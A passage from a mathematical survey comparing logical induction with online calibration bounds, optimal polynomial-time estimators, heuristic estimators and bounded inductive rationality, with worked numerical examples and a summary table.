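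If she often shades her forecasts to cancel earlier errors, she builds up a bias in one of the first two groups. If she forecasts honestly, she uses each of the 100 values about 10,000 times, and for each value the number of rainy days typically differs from the number forecast by nearly 40. These errors add up to almost 4,000 in the third group, or 0.004 per round. Shading, which beats T^(2/3) for ordinary calibration, therefore fails here. T^(2/3) is also the optimal rate for groups that don't depend on her forecasts, if the number of groups can grow like the cube of log T.

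These bounds are for the worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves smaller bounds for easier sequences and shows that they are the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Explicit bounds can still be too large to be useful. For events with many possible outcomes, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) gives a bound whose two main terms contain the constants 24 million and 768 million. A forecaster's total error can't be much larger than the number of rounds anyway, so this bound is informative only when the quantities those constants multiply are tiny relative to that number.

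### Telling forecasts from reality

Another way to judge a forecaster is to ask whether anyone can tell the real world from a simulation based on her forecasts. In the simulation, if she says 70%, it rains with probability 70%. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) considers a list of procedures, called distinguishers, that look at a case, its outcome and the forecasts, then answer 0 or 1. The forecasts are indistinguishable from reality, up to ε, if each distinguisher's chance of answering 1 differs by at most ε between the real world and the simulation.

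This turns out to be a condition on bias. Suppose a distinguisher answers 1 when the forecast was below 30% and it rained. In the simulation, a round with a forecast of 20% makes it answer 1 with probability 0.2. In reality it answers 1 if it rains and 0 if not. The difference is exactly what such a round adds to the bias on the test "was the forecast below 30%?". More generally, if a distinguisher's answer on a round is f(1) when the event happens and f(0) when it doesn't, the difference between simulation and reality is

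(p − y) × (f(1) − f(0)).

So a forecaster with little bias on the test f(1) − f(0) also passes that distinguisher. Perdomo and Recht use this to bound regret. A decision-maker can choose whichever action would be best if the forecasts were true probabilities. If the tests this requires are continuous, she does almost as well over T rounds as she would have by always taking the best single action in hindsight. Her regret is the gap between the two. Under the squared-error penalty, where the action is the forecast itself, it is at most 2√(2T), or about 0.0028 per round after a million rounds.

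Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proves a regret bound even against experts who see the current forecast before giving their own, as long as their advice varies continuously with the forecast. Logical induction's traders can also respond to the current forecast, since their orders depend on the day's prices.

In its strongest form, outcome indistinguishability allows every efficient computation as a distinguisher, so no observer with limited computing time could refute the forecasts. This resembles the logical induction criterion, except that it sets an explicit margin ε.

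### When calibration is hard to compute

For yes-or-no events, the forecaster in the worked bound needs little computing time. The problem becomes much harder when each event has many possible outcomes and the forecaster must be accurate about the whole distribution. Suppose an algorithm could reduce the weak calibration error for d outcomes to a fixed power of ε, for every precision ε, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Hazan and Kakade (2012) prove in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that one could then efficiently find approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

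In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Hazan and Kakade use a forecasting algorithm to predict how two players will play. After each forecast, they draw each player's move from a smoothed best response to the forecast for the other player. If the forecasts are calibrated, they must match the players' moves on average. A typical forecast is then close to a pair of best responses to itself, so it is an approximate equilibrium. The forecast from a randomly chosen round is an approximate equilibrium with probability above 1/2.

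This result doesn't rule out efficient forecasting of single sentences, which are either true or false. It also doesn't apply to algorithms that work only at a fixed precision ε. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) gives such an algorithm, which takes d log(1/ε) steps per round and reaches precision ε in a number of rounds polynomial in d. But the number of rounds grows exponentially as ε shrinks, and the paper proves that no algorithm can reach precision ε in polynomially many rounds if ε shrinks like a power of 1/d.

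Forecasting d separate events at once raises a similar difficulty. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) gives a method that achieves an error of ε in d^(O(1/ε)) rounds. If the exponent were exactly 1/ε, the method would need 10¹⁰ rounds to reach an error of 0.1 on ten events, and 10¹⁰⁰ rounds to reach 0.01.

The logical induction criterion guarantees no rate of convergence, so Hazan and Kakade's theorem doesn't conflict with it. Sentences about its own prices prevent a logical inductor for arithmetic from running in polynomial time, and this limit is separate from the theorem. The theorem matters when adding a rate to the criterion. An inductor required to be calibrated about d mutually exclusive sentences, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, would face the obstacle in the theorem. Its designer could still require less, by fixing the precision or by testing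 the sentences one at a time.

Checking a forecaster's calibration can be computationally hard. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) studies how far a set of forecasts must be moved to become perfectly calibrated. Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard in general, but it can be approximated to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) considers decision calibration, which covers only the errors that matter to someone choosing between actions. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can audit a forecaster for decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes.

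### Answers with a limited delay

So far, each outcome has arrived before the next forecast. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) allows delays, as when a website shows an advertisement and learns only later whether the user clicked. Its method, BOLD, runs several copies of an ordinary forecaster. A copy waiting for an outcome makes no further forecasts. If all the copies are waiting when the next forecast is due, BOLD starts a new copy.

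No copy ever experiences a delay, so its usual guarantee applies to the rounds it handles. If at most G outcomes are outstanding at once, BOLD needs at most G + 1 copies. When an ordinary forecaster's regret after n rounds is at most f(n), BOLD's is at most

(G + 1) × f(n/(G + 1)).

The same method works for the bias bound. Suppose there are 100 tests and at most 99 outcomes are outstanding at once. If a million rounds are divided equally, each of the 100 copies handles 10,000 and has a total bias of at most √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 on each test. The copies' combined bias on a test may therefore reach 100,000, or 0.1 per round. Without the delay, the bound was 0.01 per round. With the delay, it takes 100 million rounds to guarantee the same bound.

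BOLD's copies don't share what they learn, which adds to its regret. Weinberger and Ordentlich had already shown in 2002 that when the delay is fixed, no method can avoid this added regret in the worst case. An adversary can repeat each outcome 100 times, so the next block has begun by the time the forecaster sees it. However, Joulani and colleagues show that the delay adds only a fixed amount to the regret if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

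The delays needn't have a strict maximum. If they are random and independent, with an average of 100 rounds, the expected value of G over a million rounds is at most about 203. The bound depends on how many forecasts are still awaiting outcomes, so one very late outcome does little harm. But in logical induction, the number of unproved sentences can keep growing. If no outcomes have arrived, each copy has made only one forecast, and the bound doesn't rule out being wrong every time.

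### What logical induction covers and these bounds don't

These results bound the error after a stated number of rounds, which the logical induction criterion does not. They cover only a limited number of tests, whereas the criterion covers every efficient trader. Adding tests requires few extra rounds but much more computing time. For example, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. If each described a continuous test, the logarithmic bound would bring the average bias on all of them below 0.01 within about 1.4 million rounds, but the forecaster would have to run every program in every round.

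The forecaster also answers only the question it faces in each round, whereas a logical inductor has a price for every sentence on every day, and these prices become coherent in the limit. The bias bound allows a forecaster to give 60% to a sentence in one round and 60% to its negation in the next. A test can detect this only if such pairs come up often enough to affect an average.

An online forecaster also never gets feedback on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so its guarantee doesn't apply to them. Logical induction can still constrain their prices, as the limit on LIA's price swings shows.

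The bounds are most useful for claims with a known time limit, such as what a program will print if it is sure to finish within 999 rounds. BOLD then needs at most 1,000 copies. With a million tests and the rounds divided equally among the copies, the average bias is at most 0.01 after about 290 million rounds. Doubling the time limit roughly doubles the number of rounds required. If the delay has no limit, the formula gives no number of rounds.

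## Other definitions of a reasoner without predictable errors

The logical induction criterion doesn't specify when a reasoner will have corrected its errors, and according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also lacks effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. Other researchers have defined a reasoner without predictable errors without using a market. They judge the reasoner by its average error on random problems of one size, by the arguments it has already considered, or by the rewards its decisions bring.

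### As good as any efficient rival

Suppose a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers of this size are prime and that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Ruling out those divisors multiplies the chance that it's prime by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, which brings it to about 24%. The bet is worth taking if that chance is above 1 in 11, so you accept. You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

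Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives this example, with a slightly rougher figure of 22%. The estimate was sensible because it matches the share of primes among numbers that pass the same quick checks. Her definition makes this comparison with similar cases explicit. A problem is a yes-or-no question together with a probability distribution over instances of each size k. An estimator P is a program that reads an instance x and outputs a number in time polynomial in k. Let f(x) be 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

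average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k).

The averages are over random instances of size k, and ε(k) is an allowance that becomes small as k grows. The definition does not depend on when the answers arrive, so it avoids the problem of slow proofs.

Some allowance is necessary because a rival can have finitely many answers written into it. Kosoy lets the user choose how small the allowance must be. In the strictest of her main examples, it must eventually be smaller than 1/k^d for every power d, as 2^(−k) is. In a looser class, the allowance can be as large as M/k for some constant M. But M may depend on the rival, and if it is a million for some rival, the inequality gives no information about that rival until k is above a million.

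Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator's errors are almost uncorrelated with every efficient test. Let S be a test whose output lies between −1 and 1, and let c be the average of (P − f) × S. If c isn't zero, a rival can correct P by outputting P − cS. The rival's average squared error is

average of (P − f)² − 2c² + c² × average of S²,

which is lower than P's by at least c². A correlation of 0.1 would therefore let the rival improve on P by at least 0.01. Since no rival can beat P by more than ε, the correlation is at most √ε. Conversely, an estimator whose errors are uncorrelated with every test is optimal, because its difference from any rival is itself a test.

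The rival needs an approximate value of c at each size. In the exact theorem, programs therefore receive a short extra string for each size, which complexity theorists call advice.

Calibration follows from a test that picks out the instances whose estimates fall in a given range. If these are a fraction α of all instances, the share of them whose answer is yes is within √(ε/α) of that range. For example, if ε is 0.0001 and a quarter of all instances get estimates between 70% and 80%, the answer is yes for between 68% and 82% of that quarter. If only one instance in a hundred gets such an estimate, the limits widen to 60% and 90%.

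Kosoy's simplest example comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Many cryptographic methods assume that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Let F be a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Someone picks two random strings x and y of k bits and shows you F(x) and y. You have to estimate the probability that the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. F(x) determines x, so you have all the information you need, but the optimal estimate is still 50% every time.

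To see why, suppose an efficient rival had an average penalty of 0.24, below the 0.25 that the 50% estimate always receives. Answering yes with the probability the rival gives would turn its estimates into guesses that are wrong at most √0.24, or about 49%, of the time. By a standard theorem, anyone who can guess this bit efficiently with 51% accuracy can also invert F often enough to break it.

### When an optimal estimator exists

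The definition can be impossible to satisfy if each size has only one instance. Suppose the question for size k is whether the 2^k-th digit of pi is odd. One rival always answers yes and another always answers no. At every size, one of them has no penalty, so an optimal estimator must have almost none either. If no efficient program can compute these digits, no estimator is optimal, including one that always answers 50%.

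This is close to the question Good asked, and here a logical inductor does better. If no efficient method can predict the digits, its prices approach 50 cents. Kosoy's definition can still accept 50% if each size has many instances, for example when the instance is a random digit between positions 2^k and 2^(k+1). Neither of the two constant answers is then right about every instance. But proving that 50% is optimal would require proving that no efficient program can do better, which we usually can't do.

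Kosoy proves two general existence theorems. The first covers every problem but allows advice, which may be impossible to compute. For each problem size and time limit, the advice is the best program below a certain length. A rival may still use more time, so the theorem needs a special class of allowances.

Suppose the problem size is fixed, and let e(t) be the lowest average error that any permitted program can achieve in t steps. A rival with t² steps can beat the best program for t steps by at most e(t) − e(t²). Now let t be 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring each time. The gaps

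e(2) − e(4), e(4) − e(16), e(16) − e(256), …

add up to no more than e(2), which is at most 1. So at most ten of them can be 0.1 or more. As with LIA's errors, this limits how often a large gap can occur without saying when.

Kosoy's other existence theorem applies to problems for which one can efficiently generate random instances along with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. An example is deciding, given the product of two large primes, whether the second-last digit of the smaller prime is even. Someone who sees only the product may have to factor it, but it is easy to generate instances with known answers by choosing two primes and multiplying them.

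The estimator for such a problem generates l⁴ examples and tries every program of up to l bits on them, stopping each after a fixed number of steps. It uses the program with the lowest squared error. If l is 20, there are about two million programs and 160,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a finite guarantee if the examples are independent, their answers are exact, and the estimates lie between 0 and 1. With probability 99%, the chosen program's average squared error is within 0.016 of the best that any of these programs achieves.

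With a limit of about a million steps per program, the search takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, or eleven years on a machine doing a billion steps a second. Yet a 20-bit program is shorter than three characters of text. If l grows like the logarithm of the time limit, a 100-bit rival is included in the comparison only when the limit reaches about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. TradingFirm has the same difficulty with long programs.

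However, Kosoy proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree, with an average squared difference within the same kind of allowance. Two logical inductors can disagree forever, as the markets Slow and Fast do.

This agreement depends on the choice of distribution. Another distribution could give another answer, and nobody draws the number plates or bridges that matter to them from a known one. The choice matters less than it may seem, because Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator remains optimal on any subset of instances that an efficient program can recognise, though with a larger allowance. For numbers that end in 7, which are a tenth of the total, the allowance becomes ten times as large. For one particular string among 2^k equally likely ones, it becomes 2^k times as large, so the guarantee is usually useless and the definition doesn't solve the problem of a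 single important prediction.

### Estimates based on given arguments

A mathematician's best guess often comes from an argument that falls short of a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments that treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Their main open problem was whether a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that turns such arguments into estimates, can accept the good ones without accepting spurious ones.

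*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that the estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. G(Y | Π) is its estimate of a quantity Y, given a set of arguments Π. In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

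Before the estimator has seen a proof, it should have no reason to expect the estimate to go up or down. Christiano and colleagues call this condition iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, an estimator that has seen only the first proof should expect its estimate after seeing the second to be 90.5, although that estimate will be 90. This condition has to hold exactly for every set of arguments. A logical inductor satisfies a similar condition, no expected net update, but only approximately and in the long run.

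A further condition, error orthogonality, deals with correlations. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then for any quantities X and Y,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Otherwise, by its own judgment, the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X. The condition applies only to information the estimator already had. Suppose it made its estimate of 90 before seeing any proofs, and let X be the first digit. Someone who has seen the first proof expects Y to be 90.5 and knows that the old estimate of X was 4.5. For that person, the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25, but this doesn't mean the earlier estimate violated the condition.

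These conditions are easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways. An estimator that answers 0 to every question meets both, though it fails the separate requirement that its estimate of a written-out number, such as 2, equal that number. Christiano and colleagues worry about a subtler trick, in which a program checks whether the question is about one of its own later estimates and, if so, returns its current estimate. This special rule would satisfy iterated estimation without making the program any better at estimating other things.

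They hope that other requirements will exclude such tricks. Estimates should be linear, meaning that the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y. They should also respect proofs, so that an estimator shown a proof that Y is at least zero never gives a negative estimate for Y. It is an open question whether the trick is compatible with these requirements. In 2024, Neyman found an algorithm for circuits of logic gates that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but irrelevant arguments can change its estimates.

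### The cost of combining two arguments

Christiano and colleagues also tried a condition that doesn't ask the estimator about itself. They choose a probability distribution over quantities Y and call an estimate accurate with respect to a predictor X if

average of (Y − estimate) × X = 0.

This resembles Kosoy's condition on tests, but the correlation must be exactly zero, and the predictors come from the arguments supplied. For example, suppose Y = 2u + 3v, where u and v are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3v has the right average, and its error of 2u is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the estimate isn't accurate with respect to u, because the average of 2u × u is 2. Adding 2u to the estimate corrects this.

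When the predictors overlap, finding the right correction can be hard. Their test case is the average product of n random quantities that have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. If c₁₂ is the covariance of the first two quantities, and so on, the answer for four quantities is

c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃.

There is one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. For 40 quantities there are about 3 × 10²³ terms, so an argument might include only some of them. Some large sets of terms are easy to add. For example, if we divide the 40 quantities into ten groups of four and pair them only within groups, we get 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms, but we can compute their total by multiplying ten sums of three terms each.

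Now suppose that one argument computes part of the answer and another computes a different part. With four quantities, call the three terms a, b and c, and suppose the arguments give a + b and b + c. Adding these would count b twice. Christiano and colleagues draw the covariances independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the terms are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. The best weighted sum then gives each argument a weight of 2/3:

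⅔(a + b) + ⅔(b + c) = ⅔a + 4/3 b + ⅔c.

The error is ⅓a − ⅓b + ⅓c. Its average product with a + b is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, and the same is true for b + c, so neither argument helps predict it.

The weights depend on how many terms the arguments share. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. An efficient method for finding the best weighted sum is therefore very unlikely to exist. The theorem doesn't rule out cleverer ways to combine the arguments, but they conjecture that no polynomial-time method gives an estimate that is exactly accurate with respect to both arguments and itself.

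In some cases, the problem can be solved approximately by drawing random terms from the first argument and checking how many also appear in the second. Christiano and colleagues prove that this gives an approximately accurate estimate with high probability, in time polynomial in the required precision, unless the arguments nearly duplicate each other. If two arguments each contain 59,049 terms and differ in only one, the bound on the expected number of samples grows by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

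Even an accurate combination may be unreasonable. The permanent of a matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three quick estimates use the row totals, the column totals and the grand total, and give 10.5, 12 and 12.5. A natural way to combine them is

10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08.

This is very close, and the formula never gives a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers. But as far as Christiano and colleagues know, the formula isn't accurate over any natural distribution of matrices. The weighted sum of the three estimates is accurate over the distribution they study, but it can be negative even when no entry is negative.

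They conclude that accuracy can't replace the two original conditions, mainly because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. Kosoy's definition has the same problem. They still think that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its errors, but they have no satisfactory formal version of this idea. So the equations above are requirements for an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

Such an algorithm would also need protection against misleading arguments. Suppose Y is a sum of many terms, and someone shows the estimator all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. That person is much like Demski's troll, who publishes only true theorems but chooses which ones. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing each argument for every computation it contains, so that short explanations do better than long selective lists. This wouldn't stop a selective argument from fooling the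 estimator, but it could help people search for better arguments.

They regard the estimator as a generalisation of a proof checker, which checks the arguments it is given and doesn't search for its own. A logical inductor instead gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. The difference matters because they want to use the estimator to understand neural networks. If a network behaves badly on one input in a million, it may take about a million trials to see this happen once. They hope to estimate the rate from an argument about the network's internal structure, without running so many trials.

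### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of rational choice for agents that aren't logically omniscient. In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for it. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommended actions yield the high rewards promised.

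The agent's reward estimates also must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If it always expected the highest possible reward, no hypothesis could predict a higher one, and the agent would never have a reason to change.

An auction shows how an agent can meet both demands. Suppose rewards are between $0 and $1, and each hypothesis has an account. Every day, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the bid as its own estimate of the day's reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent also pays the hypotheses small allowances, which total √T dollars by day T, and hypothesis k gets a 2^(−k) share of that total.

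No account ever goes below zero, so the bids can't exceed the rewards by more than the allowances. After T days,

average estimate − average reward ≤ 1/√T,

which is at most one cent after 10,000 days. This holds whatever the rewards are.

Suppose hypothesis 5 promises 80 cents every day, and the agent earns 80 cents whenever it follows that hypothesis. The hypothesis's balance never falls, and its allowance alone brings it to $1 by day 1,024. From then on it can always bid 80 cents, so the agent's estimate is never below 80 cents. Since the agent can't overestimate by much, it must earn an average of at least 79.8 cents over a million days. Hypothesis 20 would take up to about 10¹² days to reach a $1 balance, so a hypothesis's place on the list matters here as it does in LIA.

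A hypothesis that breaks its promises loses money each time it wins. But its allowance never stops, so if it keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent will keep testing it, though less and less often. Chance can also delay a good hypothesis. Suppose an action pays $1 with probability 50%. A hypothesis that promises 50 cents only breaks even on average, so it may keep running short of money. One that promises 49 cents gains an average of one cent per test, so it eventually has enough to bid in full.

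The auction takes much less computation than LIA, because it doesn't search for prices or check plausible worlds. With ten hypotheses that each take n² steps on day n, it needs about ten million steps on day 1,000, or a hundredth of a second. Covering every polynomial-time hypothesis takes more computation, because the agent has to admit them gradually and its running time eventually exceeds any fixed polynomial.

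Oesterheld and colleagues stress that assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. Suppose a predictor runs the agent's program and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the agent won't choose. An omniscient agent that picked the left box would know that the dollar was in the right one, so it would pick the right box instead, but then the dollar would be in the left one.

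The agent in the auction has no such difficulty. Every box it opens is empty, so every winning bid is a loss, and its average estimate is at most 1/√T. It correctly learns to expect nothing, but it does badly by the standard of regret. If it opened the left box on 400 days and the right box on 600, the left box held a dollar on those 600 days, so its regret for not always choosing left is $600. The agent could not have earned that money by always choosing left, because the predictor would then have put every dollar in the right box. The auction is a fairer test here because a hypothesis is judged only by the rewards the agent receives when it follows that hypothesis.

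Two agents that can predict each other are in a similar position. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies such agents can converge to. Folk theorems in game theory usually show that rational players can reach many different outcomes, including cooperation. If several outcomes are possible, knowing that the players are rational in this sense isn't enough to predict which one they will reach.

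The requirement to keep testing can be dangerous when a hypothesis predicts a large reward for something like opening an unsafe bridge, since even one test could cause serious harm. A defender can reply that the definition is meant for long series of decisions in which no single mistake is disastrous. That restriction matters because the auction's guarantee concerns average reward and does not limit the harm from any one choice.

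### The definitions side by side

The table compares these definitions with logical induction and the online forecasters from the previous section. The finite-time entries for Kosoy's estimators and for bounded inductive rationality describe the sampling method and the auction worked out above, because the definitions themselves include no time bounds.

| Definition | What the average covers | Which tests count | What holds at a finite date | Computing cost |
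|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No average; total gains over all days and plausible worlds | Every polynomial-time trader | Nothing from the criterion; LIA caps each trader's winnings | No running time given for LIA; its known steps take exponential time or longer |
| Online forecasting of yes-or-no events | Rounds so far | A finite list of continuous tests | With N tests, average bias of at most √(N/T) after T rounds | About 20N test evaluations per round |
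| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Random instances of one size | Every polynomial-time test | With 99% probability, squared error within 0.016 of the best program of up to 20 bits | Polynomial, but about eleven years for the 20-bit search; some problems need advice that may be uncomputable |
| Heuristic estimators | Nothing for iterated estimation; a chosen distribution for accuracy | Estimates based on the arguments supplied | The equations would hold exactly from the start, but no satisfactory estimator is known | Unknown; finding the best weighted sum of two arguments can be #P-hard |
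| Bounded inductive rationality | Decisions so far | Every efficiently computable hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects | Average overestimate of at most 1/√T after T decisions | The cost of running every admitted hypothesis each day |
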